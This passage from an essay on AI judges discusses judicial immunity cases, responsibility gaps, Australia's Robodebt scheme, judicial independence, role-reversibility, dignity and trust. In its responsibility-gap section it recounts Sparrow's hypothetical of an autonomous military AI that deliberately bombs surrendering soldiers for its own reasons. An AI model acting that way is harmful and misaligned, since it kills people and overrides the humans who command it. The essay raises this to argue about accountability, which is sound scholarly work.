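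Critics think judges' immunity goes too far. The Institute for Justice (2024), a public-interest law firm, describes a judge who ordered a driver to write an apology within 30 days to the police officer who had pulled him over, or go to jail. The institute complains that immunity makes it "all but impossible" to hold judges accountable for such orders.

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, T. Matthew Phillips argued that a judge loses judicial immunity if she lets AI decide. Yona's *No Can Sue* recounts that Phillips filed five motions in his Nevada divorce, and that Judge Mari Parlade denied them together as frivolous because they lacked a required heading. Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that software had reviewed the motions and that Parlade had never looked at them. This was weak evidence, since a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake.

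Phillips argued that a judge who hands a ruling wholly to AI has not performed a judicial act. This is roughly the claim that an AI cannot judge, in a form a court could rule on. In August 2026 Gloria Navarro, a federal judge, rejected the argument and dismissed his suit with prejudice, so he can't file the same claim again. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made by AI* (Berman, 2026) quotes the test she applied. The test has four factors: whether the act was a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealings with the judge as a judge. None of these factors concerns how much thought the judge gave the ruling.

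Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI or whether a judge may delegate a ruling to AI. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that Parlade did. In Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, Volokh says the remaining options are an appeal in the state courts, other legal remedies, and a disciplinary complaint. Because Parlade is a human judge, the case leaves open what would happen if a state gave the office to a program and there was no judge to sue.

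A judge in Esquel, Argentina, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for theft, in an opinion that still contained a chatbot's remark that the rewritten passage was "ready to copy and paste". According to Playtech's *Unui condamnat i-a fost anulată sentința la închisoare*, three appeal judges annulled the conviction because they couldn't tell whether the reasoning was the judge's or the tool's. They ordered a new trial before a different judge and sent the file to the provincial high court, which could examine whether the first judge had broken its rules on AI.

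### What carries over to a program

Correction is the part of accountability that is easiest to apply to an AI judge. A human court could hear the seller's appeal just as it hears appeals from human judges' rulings. Once auditors found that postcodes had affected rulings, the court could also delete the postcodes from every past file, run the cases again and reopen those that came out differently. This wouldn't work with a human judge, because she can't put aside her prejudices and redo ten years of cases.

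This works only if the court has kept the files and the exact version of the program. A contract that lets the supplier retire old versions would remove the remedy. The court also has to look for errors itself, because few people will pay for an appeal when £500 is at stake.

The program can give reasons too, and can reply to objections at greater length than a busy judge. But if Tasioulas is right that AI systems can't commit themselves to anything, a person has to take responsibility for those replies. It is even harder to sanction a program. Withdrawing a faulty one protects the next seller as well as dismissing a bad judge would, but the seller who has already lost may feel that somebody wronged him, and withdrawing the program doesn't punish anyone.

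### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that when a learning machine does harm, there may be no one responsible. He thinks people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and choosing freely between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, its instructions determine who had control. If someone uses a candle normally and burns his house down, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

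A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings after it was installed. Better engineering couldn't have ruled it out either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

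Matthias considers having a human expert check each result. He thinks this would defeat the purpose of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, because hospitals would use it where they had no expert. A court that buys a program because it has too few judges is in much the same position.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used a similar gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. There was no malfunction, and the AI had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs:

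1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon unless people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. With a fully autonomous weapon, they cannot justly hold the designers, the commanding officer or the machine responsible.
3. So it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

He defends the first premise by saying that we owe it even to our enemies to take responsibility for killing them, and that killing them without anyone doing so treats them like vermin. He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed.

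The second premise needs a separate argument for each candidate. The designers may have warned the army about the risk, and in any case they don't control what an autonomous machine chooses, any more than parents control their grown-up children. An officer is responsible when his artillery shells land in the wrong place, but shells don't choose their targets as an autonomous machine does. Sparrow thinks we can hold the machine itself responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could cut an AI's wages or destroy it, but he thinks this would be punishment only if the AI's suffering were real enough that we would owe it compensation if it turned out to be innocent. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Cogley calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

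The burglar's case is the nearest judicial parallel. The state takes two years of his life, and he can reasonably ask who decided that. If Sparrow is right about weapons, a state that lets a program sentence him may show him a similar disrespect, even if the sentence is fair. Such disrespect is harder to feel in the case of the £500.

But courts can avoid part of the problem by freezing a program, testing that version and forbidding further changes, which would be pointless for an elevator that has to adapt. The officials who approve it still can't predict each ruling, but they might know, for example, that it gets 3% of car disputes wrong. Matthias says that such a statistic doesn't settle who is responsible for a particular error. He may be right, but somebody decided that 3% was acceptable, and the seller can demand that they defend that decision. They might do so, for instance, by showing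 that the judges who used to hear these cases got 5% wrong.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that it is incoherent to suppose a machine makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. Sparrow's best answer is his comparison with child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes choices his commander doesn't control, yet he is too young to be held fully responsible. A machine might be in the same position, so the objection doesn't rule out a gap in responsibility.

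### Someone who agrees to take the blame

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that the holder of a prestigious office agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige. A minister or a senior judge could take charge of an AI court on those terms. This meets part of Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the office-holder took the job voluntarily.

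Judges already take responsibility for words they didn't write. In The Independent's *Judge admits using ‘jolly useful’ ChatGPT to write court ruling*, the English appeal judge Lord Justice Birss says he takes "full personal responsibility" for a paragraph that ChatGPT wrote for him. But Birss had read the paragraph and already knew the area of law, whereas a minister who accepts responsibility for 10,000 AI rulings hasn't read any of them. If the minister chose the program carefully and watched it closely, he might resign over an error he could not have prevented, and the seller would still have no one to blame.

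Human judges often leave the seller without someone to blame too. A judge who listens carefully to both men and believes the wrong one has done nothing to deserve punishment. So the gap deprives the seller of someone to blame only in cases where a human judge would have been at fault, perhaps because she took a bribe or didn't read the file. A program won't take a bribe, but the people who supply or use it can do comparable things. A supplier might hide a bad test result, or a ministry might ignore one. Those people had control in Matthias's sense, and we can blame them in the ordinary way.

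Responsibility also involves more than blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which concerns preventing harm. A minister who explains the program to parliament helps with public accountability, but the seller may still not know why he lost.

### Who owes the seller a reply?

Suppose the seller writes to everyone who might be responsible to complain about the postcodes, and nobody tells him anything about his case. A court clerk replies that the program made the ruling. The supplier says that its contract is with the ministry, not with him, and that how the program works is a trade secret. The minister says he can't comment on individual cases because the courts are independent.

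What he could fairly ask of them depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What the seller can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The program misjudged a close case, within its known error rate | Nobody in particular | An appeal, and a defence of the error rate from whoever accepted it |
| The supplier's own tests had shown that postcodes mattered, and it kept quiet | The supplier | An explanation, and compensation if the law provides for it |
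| The ministry never tested for postcodes | The minister and his officials | A public explanation and a review of past cases |
| A clerk gave the program another man's file | The court | An apology and a fresh ruling |

The losing party can't know at the start which kind of complaint he has, so the court, whose order takes his £500, has to reply first. A legislature could require a senior judge to answer every complaint. But to judge whether a phrase like "a bit noisy in second" was a warning, she would have to read the file and make up her own mind, which amounts to hearing the case again. If the program decides 10,000 disputes and one loser in twenty complains, the judges have 500 cases to hear. That still saves them a lot of work, but the other 9,500 losers never get a human answer, some because they are satisfied and some because they have given up.

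A federal court has already stopped an agency from relying on a vendor's secret algorithm. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when the vendor began using its proprietary algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. The court sided with her because the vendor had disclosed neither the factors in the algorithm nor an individual rationale for the cut. It did not need to decide whether anyone was to blame.

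It is less clear whether a losing party could sue a developer. *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney’s AI-Disciplinary Referral* (Mealey's, 2026) reports on an attorney who sued after court officials referred her for discipline over AI errors in her brief. The judge held that the officials were immune and declined to take up her product liability claims against OpenAI, which remain undecided.

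### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a good test of whether ministers and officials will answer for automated decisions. The scheme claimed back welfare payments that people had supposedly received by under-reporting their earnings. Its software, which did not use AI, divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight of the year.

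But many people on benefits work for only part of the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the software treated her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, even while she was out of work. It calculated a debt, although she had reported everything correctly and owed nothing. She had to find old payslips to prove it.

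In 2021 Bernard Murphy, a Federal Court judge, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

People could appeal their debts throughout Australia's Robodebt scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, set aside several of these debts because an average doesn't prove what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. The department didn't appeal. His decisions were unpublished, so few other people could use them, and the scheme continued for another two years. It collapsed after the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. An appeal can therefore correct one person's ruling and leave the same error in hundreds of thousands of others, which is a good reason to make a court rerun its past cases when it finds a fault.

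A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department responsible, did nothing of substance after receiving information that pointed to the scheme's illegality. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred individuals for possible civil or criminal action.

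In 2024 a separate public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. It couldn't punish those who had already left, including Campbell. A 2020 settlement gave the victims A$112 million on top of refunds. The commission's evidence led the victims to challenge that settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

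Robodebt had no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias describes. Anyone could understand the calculation, and officials could have stopped it at any time in those four years. The commission named people, but its findings did not come until 2023, and the penalties were light. Defenders of AI judges are right that a minister can be made to answer, but the seller shouldn't expect it to happen quickly.

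A court would have less reason than the department to ignore evidence that its program is wrong. The department decided that people owed money and then collected it for the government, whereas a court has no stake in whether the buyer or the seller wins. The court would have a similar conflict of interest, though, if the ministry that supplied the program were also a party to the case.

### Independence

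Judges answer to few people partly so that they can rule against the government. If a minister could demote a judge for her rulings, litigants could hardly expect her to rule against the minister. So governments usually leave it to higher courts to correct rulings, and make judges hard to dismiss. Congress can't even cut a US federal judge's pay. Because these protections cover all judges, some bad ones keep their jobs.

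This makes it awkward to say that a minister should answer for an AI judge, because a minister who takes the blame for its rulings will want some control over them. Suppose the seller had bought the car at a government auction and is now suing the ministry because the gearbox was already failing. The ministry chose the program that will hear his case, pays for it and can order an update. Tenure would protect a human judge hearing the case, but a program needs some other protection. The courts could hold the contract, require the judges' consent to any change, and publish test results from before and after each change.

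Stern doubts that judges will build these systems or understand how they work. She quotes the UN's special rapporteur on judicial independence, who warned in 2025 that governments "and even private companies" could exert influence through the design and training of AI for courts. A supplier could also alter the law in practice unintentionally, without any decision by a judge or legislator, if an unrelated change in training made a new version more lenient towards sellers. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, propose a secure sandbox under the judiciary's control for testing frontier models, which would at least let judges find such changes.

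But Stern also thinks the comparison has to take account of the courts a country actually has. Some governments pressure their judges, and in some democracies even the highest courts have become political. Even a well-meaning judge may then publish reasons that leave out part of why she ruled as she did. Stern suggests that AI might have advantages in such a country that it would lack where judges are independent.

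She immediately acknowledges that governments can influence algorithms too. A government willing to pressure its judges will probably interfere with the software as well. A single program is a tempting target, as Volokh saw. The government may need only a compliant supplier to control it, whereas any judge can refuse or resign and say why.

Software would be easier to check. Opposition lawyers could test it for political bias by swapping the defendants' party affiliations, much as Volokh would swap a witness's race. But they would need access to the version the courts actually use, and someone other than the government would have to guarantee that access. Countries that can guarantee it probably have fairly independent judges already, so Stern's suggestion would be hardest to carry out safely where it is most attractive.

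## Does a judge have to be a fellow human being?

Suppose a future program believes what it writes, decides cases for the reasons it gives, and works in a court that no government can tamper with. Officials explain and correct its mistakes. The program sentences a burglar to two years in prison, in an opinion as good as any judge's. He might still object that the program will never spend a night in a cell, and that no human being decided to send him to prison.

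### Judges who could be defendants

The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson turned this complaint into an argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a liberal democracy, the people who judge should also be subject to judgment, both its procedures and its effects, which they call role-reversibility. A judge who sentences a burglar today could be tried for drink-driving next year, but a program could not.

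They think a judge who could stand in the defendant's place takes the decision more seriously, because she can see how grave it is from his side. This role-reversibility also lets citizens regard judgments as their own. In Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, Frank Pasquale quotes what they think a judge and a burglar should each be able to say. The judge should be able to tell the burglar that she is applying limits that "we have decided to impose on ourselves", and that he just happens to be the one who must answer to them. The burglar should be able to say that citizens do the judging themselves, and that it just happens to be someone else's turn to judge.

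Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the jury as their model. Twelve people leave their jobs for a week, decide whether a man broke into a house, and go home. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think it matters more that jurors respond to the task as humans, not as officials, than that they bring the common sense juries are often praised for. Even if a jury reaches the same verdict a judge would have reached, they think it has made the trial a democratic act and recognised the burden judging places on people.

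Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility is a reason to keep some judging human, even if machines become demonstrably better by every utilitarian measure. So they think it matters even if it never makes a verdict more accurate. In the terms used earlier, this is a claim that an AI may not judge.

Their condition combines legal position with experience, and a judge can have one without the other. A judge is in the right legal position if she lives under the law she applies. Pasquale stresses experience, and thinks courts owe litigants a hearing from someone who can viscerally feel what the boredom and violence of prison would be like. A wealthy judge who has never known anyone in prison lives under the law but may have little idea of what the prison sentences she imposes are like. A conscious program might have a vivid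 idea of prison and still not be subject to the law.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022) point out in *Rule by Automation* that judges and defendants rarely trade places. Judges often keep their posts for decades and judge people much poorer than themselves. If judges must have a realistic chance of becoming defendants, a lot of human judging fails the test too. Sparks and Jayaram also doubt that the mere possibility of trading places is enough. They imagine a society that picks some children at random and makes them rulers for life, with wide discretion to interpret the law. Every subject could have been a ruler, but it would be hard to see the rulers' decisions as an outcome of democracy.

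The example shows that it isn't enough for everyone to have had a chance of becoming a judge. It is a weaker objection to the idea that judges must live under the law they apply. A judge may never burgle a house, but if she decides that "a bit noisy in second" is enough of a warning, that rule applies to her when she buys her next car. Sparks and Jayaram also recognise that, on Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view, role-reversibility comes in degrees, with a jury having a great deal of it, a career judge some, and a program none.

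Because the argument is about democracy, it has little force outside the state's courts. If a buyer and a seller choose an arbitrator from abroad, neither can complain that she isn't a fellow citizen. The same would be true if they chose a program.

### What is role-reversibility for?

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) rejects the argument. He calls role-reversibility a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and argues that AI judges may be able to secure those ends without it. A year later, however, he opposed AI judges, arguing that correlations can't justify a ruling.

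Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks role-reversibility is necessary for democratic government while judges are human, but may not be once AI judges replace them. A rough comparison is two children sharing a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses so that the slices are equal. If a machine cuts the cake to the nearest gram, the slices can be equal without that rule. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes more generally that a formal ideal and its purpose may go together only because of the facts at the time. Disruptive technologies can change those facts, so he thinks people should examine the ideal and the purpose separately.

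His abstract does not list the ends that role-reversibility serves, and the reply depends on what they are. One obvious candidate is restraint. In the republican tradition, which Sparks and Jayaram trace to Aristotle's idea of ruling and being ruled in turn, people who may later be subject to the same power have a motive not to be harsh. A program has no such motive, but the legislators who approve it do, because any harsh sentence they let it impose for burglary would also apply to their own children if they were convicted of it.

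Role-reversibility might also make judges careful, since a judge who feels how much is at stake is presumably less likely to skim the file. Here too, a program could do without role-reversibility, because it can read the whole file without fearing prison, and testers can check whether it overlooks evidence.

Condemnation is harder to replace. When a court convicts the burglar, the community condemns what he did through one or more of its members. If a program convicts him, no citizen has considered his case. A defender of AI judges can point out that the community already condemned burglary by outlawing it, and that elected officials chose the program. But the law condemns burglary in general, and somebody still has to condemn this man for this burglary. No citizen considers the case of a driver fined by a red-light camera either, and he probably feels caught more than condemned. That hardly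 matters for a fine, but it matters more for two years in prison.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply therefore works fairly well for restraint and care, but not obviously for this expressive purpose. People might learn to hear a program's sentence as the community's own, just as they accept a verdict that a court clerk reads out, though in the clerk's case twelve people decided the verdict.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would probably reject this reply because they deny that role-reversibility is only a means. If self-government consists partly in citizens judging one another, a program can't do that judging for them any more than it can vote for them. To answer this, a critic has to argue that democracy requires citizens to control the judging but not to do it themselves. That position is reasonable, since most citizens never judge a case and few conclude that they don't govern themselves. But it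 needs an argument about democracy as well as one about what AI can do.

### Freedom from other people's discretion

Sparks and Jayaram's main argument is that automation could make the burglar freer and more equal. They use the neo-republican theory of freedom associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this theory, a slave isn't free even if her kind master never interferes with her, because he could change his mind. An agent dominates another person if he can interfere with her choices intentionally and arbitrarily, meaning that nothing controls how he uses his power. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

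The rule of law reduces domination because officials have to follow rules. But officials still decide whatever the rules leave open. Suppose a judge may sentence a burglar to anything from one year to three. He will dress well and try to look sorry, because his sentence depends partly on whether she likes him. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system can't dominate him, because it isn't an agent and has no will. If its rules are fixed and sufficiently transparent, he can also know in advance how it will treat him.

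Pettit thinks official discretion is acceptable as long as citizens have good reason to trust the officials, can contest their decisions, and share control over laws that rest on reasons everyone can accept. He regards losing under those conditions as bad luck rather than domination. Sparks and Jayaram object that a law allowing police searches on "reasonable suspicion" could meet all these conditions, yet courts would often defer to the officer because the phrase is vague. They suspect that anyone who has been searched without consent will agree that the officer still had the upper hand.

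A critic can object that the program only carries out its designer's will. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then, the burglar has nobody to flatter, because the designer made general choices in advance and did not decide his case. They would also require that the people's representatives put the program in place, that citizens can contest its decisions, and that it use only factors everyone could accept as relevant. A bank's private lending algorithm may meet none of these conditions, and they accept that it would then simply transmit the bankers' will.

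Language models fit this picture less well than simple rules do, because rewording a question can change their answers. A burglar whose sentence depended on such a model might worry about his phrasing much as he would worry about a judge's mood. No person would have arbitrary power over him, but he still couldn't predict his sentence.

Some republicans also think domination doesn't need a dominator. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man or a woman, but only a male victim could count on the law to punish his attacker. She thinks the men in the park are not dominated, because society gives them a standing that it denies to women. On this view, a program that gave longer sentences to people from poor postcodes would treat them as lesser citizens even though it had no will.

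Sparks and Jayaram think automation can help with equal standing too, because a program never twists a rule in bad faith and designers can limit the factors it uses. They also cite the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who sees an advantage in inheriting laws from the dead, since the dead can't be anyone's social superiors, and the same is true of a program. But a program's supplier issues updates, and the people who work for the supplier are alive and may have a good deal of power.

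### Someone to resent

Sparks and Jayaram still expect anyone who imagines an automated system sending him to prison to feel deeply uneasy, even if the sentence is perfectly just. They suggest that a different kind of role-reversibility is missing. A burglar can evaluate the judge who is evaluating him. If he thinks she is a snob, he can resent her for it, and she may mind. In a caste system, by contrast, the lower castes have no standing to blame the upper ones. Being able to blame an official gives people some influence over her and makes the vulnerability mutual.

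People can criticise a program, but Sparks and Jayaram think it makes little sense to resent one. They compare it to a low-level bureaucrat bound by rules. People can still complain about what he did, but once they realise he had no choice, they have no one to blame, except perhaps a distant rule-maker. This problem is more than a responsibility gap, because the burglar may want someone to resent even when the program has made no mistake.

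They are not sure how much this matters. They say a marriage would lack something important if the partners shared every decision fairly but never reproached each other. But society isn't like a marriage, and perhaps being able to criticise the program is enough.

In a footnote, they allow that people might sensibly blame a highly advanced AI that had something equivalent to a will. The sincere program that sentenced the burglar might be such an AI. But it would also be an agent with power over him, so it could dominate him in Pettit's sense, and the argument that automation makes him freer would lose its main premise. The wish to escape another's will therefore conflicts with the wish to have someone to resent, whether the judge is a human or a machine.

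### Being recognised

Two papers in the 2026 volume of the journal *Philosophy of AI* discuss dignity in court, but they differ in whose dignity they focus on. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, is concerned mainly with the person the decision is about. She borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. She thinks a court shows a defendant this respect only if somebody bears the moral weight of the decision, by making it their own and knowing what it means for that defendant's life in particular. If a program chooses the sentence and an official reads it out, nobody has done this, even if a good judge would have chosen the same sentence.

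A defender of AI judges could reply that using the same program for everyone would treat them all as equals. Susienka thinks it would treat them alike without recognising any of them, because recognition requires a self-conscious judge who shares the defendant's vulnerability. Even if an AI could bear the weight of judging, she questions whether humans should let it, because it wouldn't have the obligations that people have to one another. But a judge's special duties to a defendant come with the office, so Susienka needs to explain why a program couldn't acquire them by being appointed.

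Her argument about statistics is weaker. She objects that an AI would judge her by her postcode or her parents' actions, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. That is too strong, since a doctor who knows that a drug helps nine patients in ten has some reason to give it to the next one. A judge who gives a first offender a shorter sentence may also be relying on what first offenders usually do. A program that processes the whole file might even pick up more about the burglar than a busy judge would. Susienka's better point is that even then, the burglar's life would not matter to the program.

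This standard is demanding for human judges too. Susienka thinks something is wrong with a judge who makes a life-changing decision and feels nothing. But suppose a judge went numb years ago and still listens carefully, explains her decision and looks the burglar she is sentencing in the eye. He can't tell her apart from a judge who will lie awake over his sentence. If her numbness means she fails to respect him, many defendants already have the same complaint. If she does respect him, then bearing the weight of a decision consists mostly in what a judge does, and a program with no feelings might be able to do more of it than Susienka allows.

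Susienka's view starts from the same fact as Sparks and Jayaram's main argument, that a human being has power over the burglar's next two years. They see a threat to his freedom, while she sees a chance for someone to take him seriously. A defendant may reasonably care more about either, depending on the judges he has met. Susienka accepts that someone from a group courts have treated unfairly might prefer an AI, and she doesn't want to stop him from having one. She also allows that AI may sometimes be the best option available. She defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she wants public debate to settle which ones.

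But she also thinks that handing over these decisions damages the people who used to make them, and a defendant can't waive that objection for everyone else. Citizens may lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society. A judge who has to send someone to prison under a harsh law sees what the law does to that person, and may begin to ask whether it should change. D'Amato expected legislatures to reform the law once computers decided cases. But even with excellent statistics on sentences, legislators might hear less about what needed reforming, because there would be no judges to tell them that a sentence had felt wrong.

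### The standing of judges

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons think technology can't reduce the dignity people have simply as humans, though people can fail to respect it, so they focus on judges' social dignity, which comes from their role and can rise or fall. If a stranger who doesn't recognize a judge spits near her feet as she walks to lunch, he insults her as a person but doesn't lower her standing as a judge.

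Some argue that judges earn much of their standing by working out and explaining their reasons. A judge who relies on ready-made answers from a program becomes an overseer of its output. They would let AI do a clerk's work, such as finding precedents and drafting memos, but they doubt that it can replace a trusted colleague. A judge feels some pressure to reconsider when a respected colleague disagrees with her, but she can easily ignore a program.

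Tamez and Symons consider the objection that courts don't exist to make judges respectable, so a loss of status for judges might be worth it if algorithms led to fairer sentences and fewer people in prison. They reply that the benefits so far are too small, and that sentencing tools can tie judges to one philosophy of punishment. Better tools could answer this reply, so it supports only the claim that an AI should not judge yet. Tamez and Symons also insist that AI must not replace judges, which requires a reason that would still hold if the tools improved.

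Their best candidate is that the judiciary's dignity is part of society's "critical social infrastructure". People obey rulings they dislike partly because they respect the court, so everyone may suffer if judges lose that respect. But this is a prediction about how the public would react. A court that used a good program might also earn respect, especially if it replaced one that took five years to hear a claim.

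### Why do people accept juries?

Stern's comparison with juries offers a way to test these arguments. A jury has several things that an AI judge would lack, but unlike an AI judge it gives no reasons:

| | Jury | Human judge | AI judge that writes opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives reasons | No | Usually | Yes |
| Lives under the law it applies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives up its power after the case | Yes | No | No |
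| Can feel the weight of the decision | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, yet people don't find them more objectionable than a program that writes careful opinions. Stern infers from this that people miss the human element in automated decisions more than they miss the explanation.

The inference is plausible, but being human and giving reasons might partly substitute for each other. People may accept a jury's silence because the jurors are fellow citizens, and a judge's power because she explains how she uses it. If so, a program would need to explain its decisions especially well, because it is not a fellow citizen. So even if Stern is right about juries, they are not a precedent for a program that gives no reasons.

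Tamez and Symons explain the acceptance of juries differently. They note that secrecy protects jurors from pressure and bribes, and they say people can be fairly certain that a jury followed a trustworthy procedure and can find an individual responsible for the decision. The claim about procedure is reasonable, although a well-tested program could follow a trustworthy procedure too. The claim about an individual doesn't fit juries, because twelve people decide in private and no single juror answers for the verdict.

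Role-reversibility fits juries better. It also helps explain why jurors don't seem like tyrants despite having so much discretion, which is a puzzle for Sparks and Jayaram. Jurors have power over one defendant for a few days and then go back to being ordinary citizens, so they have little chance to become a ruling class. A program would keep its power from one case to the next, as a career judge does.

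But juries differ from programs in too many ways for the comparison to settle the matter. They are an old institution, they usually need wide agreement among their members, and they work under a judge. People could accept juries for any of these reasons. Public acceptance also doesn't prove that juries are fair, since people once accepted trial by ordeal.

### Merciful judges and merciful judgments

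In a later paper, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on it, and that nobody can automate it even in principle. A judge who can imagine herself on trial may be more willing to show the defendant mercy.

Mercy is different from equity, which means bending a rule to avoid an injustice. Suppose a lost walker breaks into an empty cottage during a blizzard and eats the food he finds there. A judge who spares him punishment can give reasons that would apply to anyone in his position, and a program might learn to recognise those reasons. Mercy gives someone less punishment than he deserves, although he has no right to leniency.

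Volokh wants merciful judgments, whether or not they come from merciful judges. If a program gives the burglar eighteen months when he deserves two years, he leaves prison on the same day as he would if a merciful judge had given him that sentence. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could reply that a program that shortens sentences whenever certain facts appear is only following a more lenient rule. Mercy is not something a defendant can demand, but the next burglar with the same facts could demand the same reduction.

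They may be right about what mercy is, but defendants might do better with the lenient rule. Someone who hopes for mercy has to please whoever can grant it, much as Pettit's slave depends on a kind master. Sympathy is also uneven, as the experiment with the false visa showed, so a defendant with a duller story can get a longer sentence than someone who deserves the same punishment.

A legislature could let a program set sentences under lenient rules and give a human official the power to pardon. The official would still have the kind of discretion that worries Sparks and Jayaram, and prisoners would still have to plead with her. But she could only shorten the program's sentences, so a prisoner who displeased her would not serve any longer than the program had set.

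## Can an AI judge be trusted, or only relied on?

The philosopher Annette Baier separated trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Her example was Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been late and annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were only counting on his habits. Baier thought that people who trust someone also count on that person's goodwill. They let the person look after something they care about, allow some discretion in how it is done, and accept that the person could use that discretion to harm them.

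Litigants are in a similar position, though they have less choice about it. A judge who gives the burglar three years because his victim's brother bribed her betrays him. If a program gives him the same sentence because it misread a date in the file, he has good reason to be angry, but it is doubtful that the program has betrayed him.

### Goodwill and responsibility

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission said that people should establish a relationship of trust with AI. Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that this is impossible on the most common definitions of trust. On affective accounts, we trust people because we think they mean us well, but an AI has no emotions and so can't mean anyone well. On normative accounts, we trust people to do what they ought to do and hold them responsible if they don't, but we can't hold an AI responsible. On the rational account,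 trusting something just means having good grounds to expect it to do what we want. AI can meet this standard, but Ryan thinks it describes reliance rather than trust.

If Ryan is right, an AI can't be trusted. But he wasn't writing about courts, and to conclude that an AI shouldn't be allowed to judge cases, a critic also has to show that litigants must be able to trust their judge, and that relying on her isn't enough.

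Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, argue that AI can be trustworthy. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Goodwill can strengthen this disposition but isn't required. An AI's obligations come from its functions, which depend on what its designers intended and what it has a history of doing successfully. Suppose a court built a program to apply the law on used cars and kept it because it applied that law well. On this account, the program would be trustworthy if it were strongly disposed to keep applying that law.

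Kelp and Simion's account lets a litigant complain that the program did not do what it was for. But a washing machine that leaves shirts dirty also fails at its function, and nobody thinks it wrongs its owner. A judge who takes a bribe both fails to do her job and wrongs the people in front of her. The account covers only the first failure, so it does not give Ryan's critics everything they might want.

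### Does a litigant need more than reliance?

A defender of AI judges can accept Ryan's conclusion and say that reliance is all a litigant needs. The seller in the car dispute wants the court to apply the rule about hidden faults to him as it would to anyone else. If a program does this in nearly every case, it is hard to see what he would gain if it also wished him well.

Demanding goodwill from a judge would be strange anyway. Baier's account fits friends and babysitters, who should look after the people who trust them. The buyer and the seller want opposite rulings, so a judge devoted to the seller's welfare would have to step aside. Both men need a judge committed to treating them fairly under the law. Ryan's point about responsibility therefore matters more in court than his point about emotions.

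A judge's commitment is most useful in cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the buyer's garage report has an obviously forged signature, which the seller hasn't noticed. A judge who cares about getting the case right would stop and ask about it. A program might too, but if nobody tested it on forged reports, its good record on ordinary files is weak evidence that it will. People can rely on a program for the kinds of case it has already handled, but when they trust a person, they expect fair treatment even in cases they haven't imagined.

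This difference is smaller than it looks, because we mostly infer a judge's commitment from her record, and we can be wrong about her. A program that had handled thousands of unusual cases sensibly would give us similar grounds for confidence about the next one. But no one would owe the litigant this care. Whether that is a serious loss depends on the earlier arguments about accountability and recognition, and calling it "trust" doesn't add a new argument.

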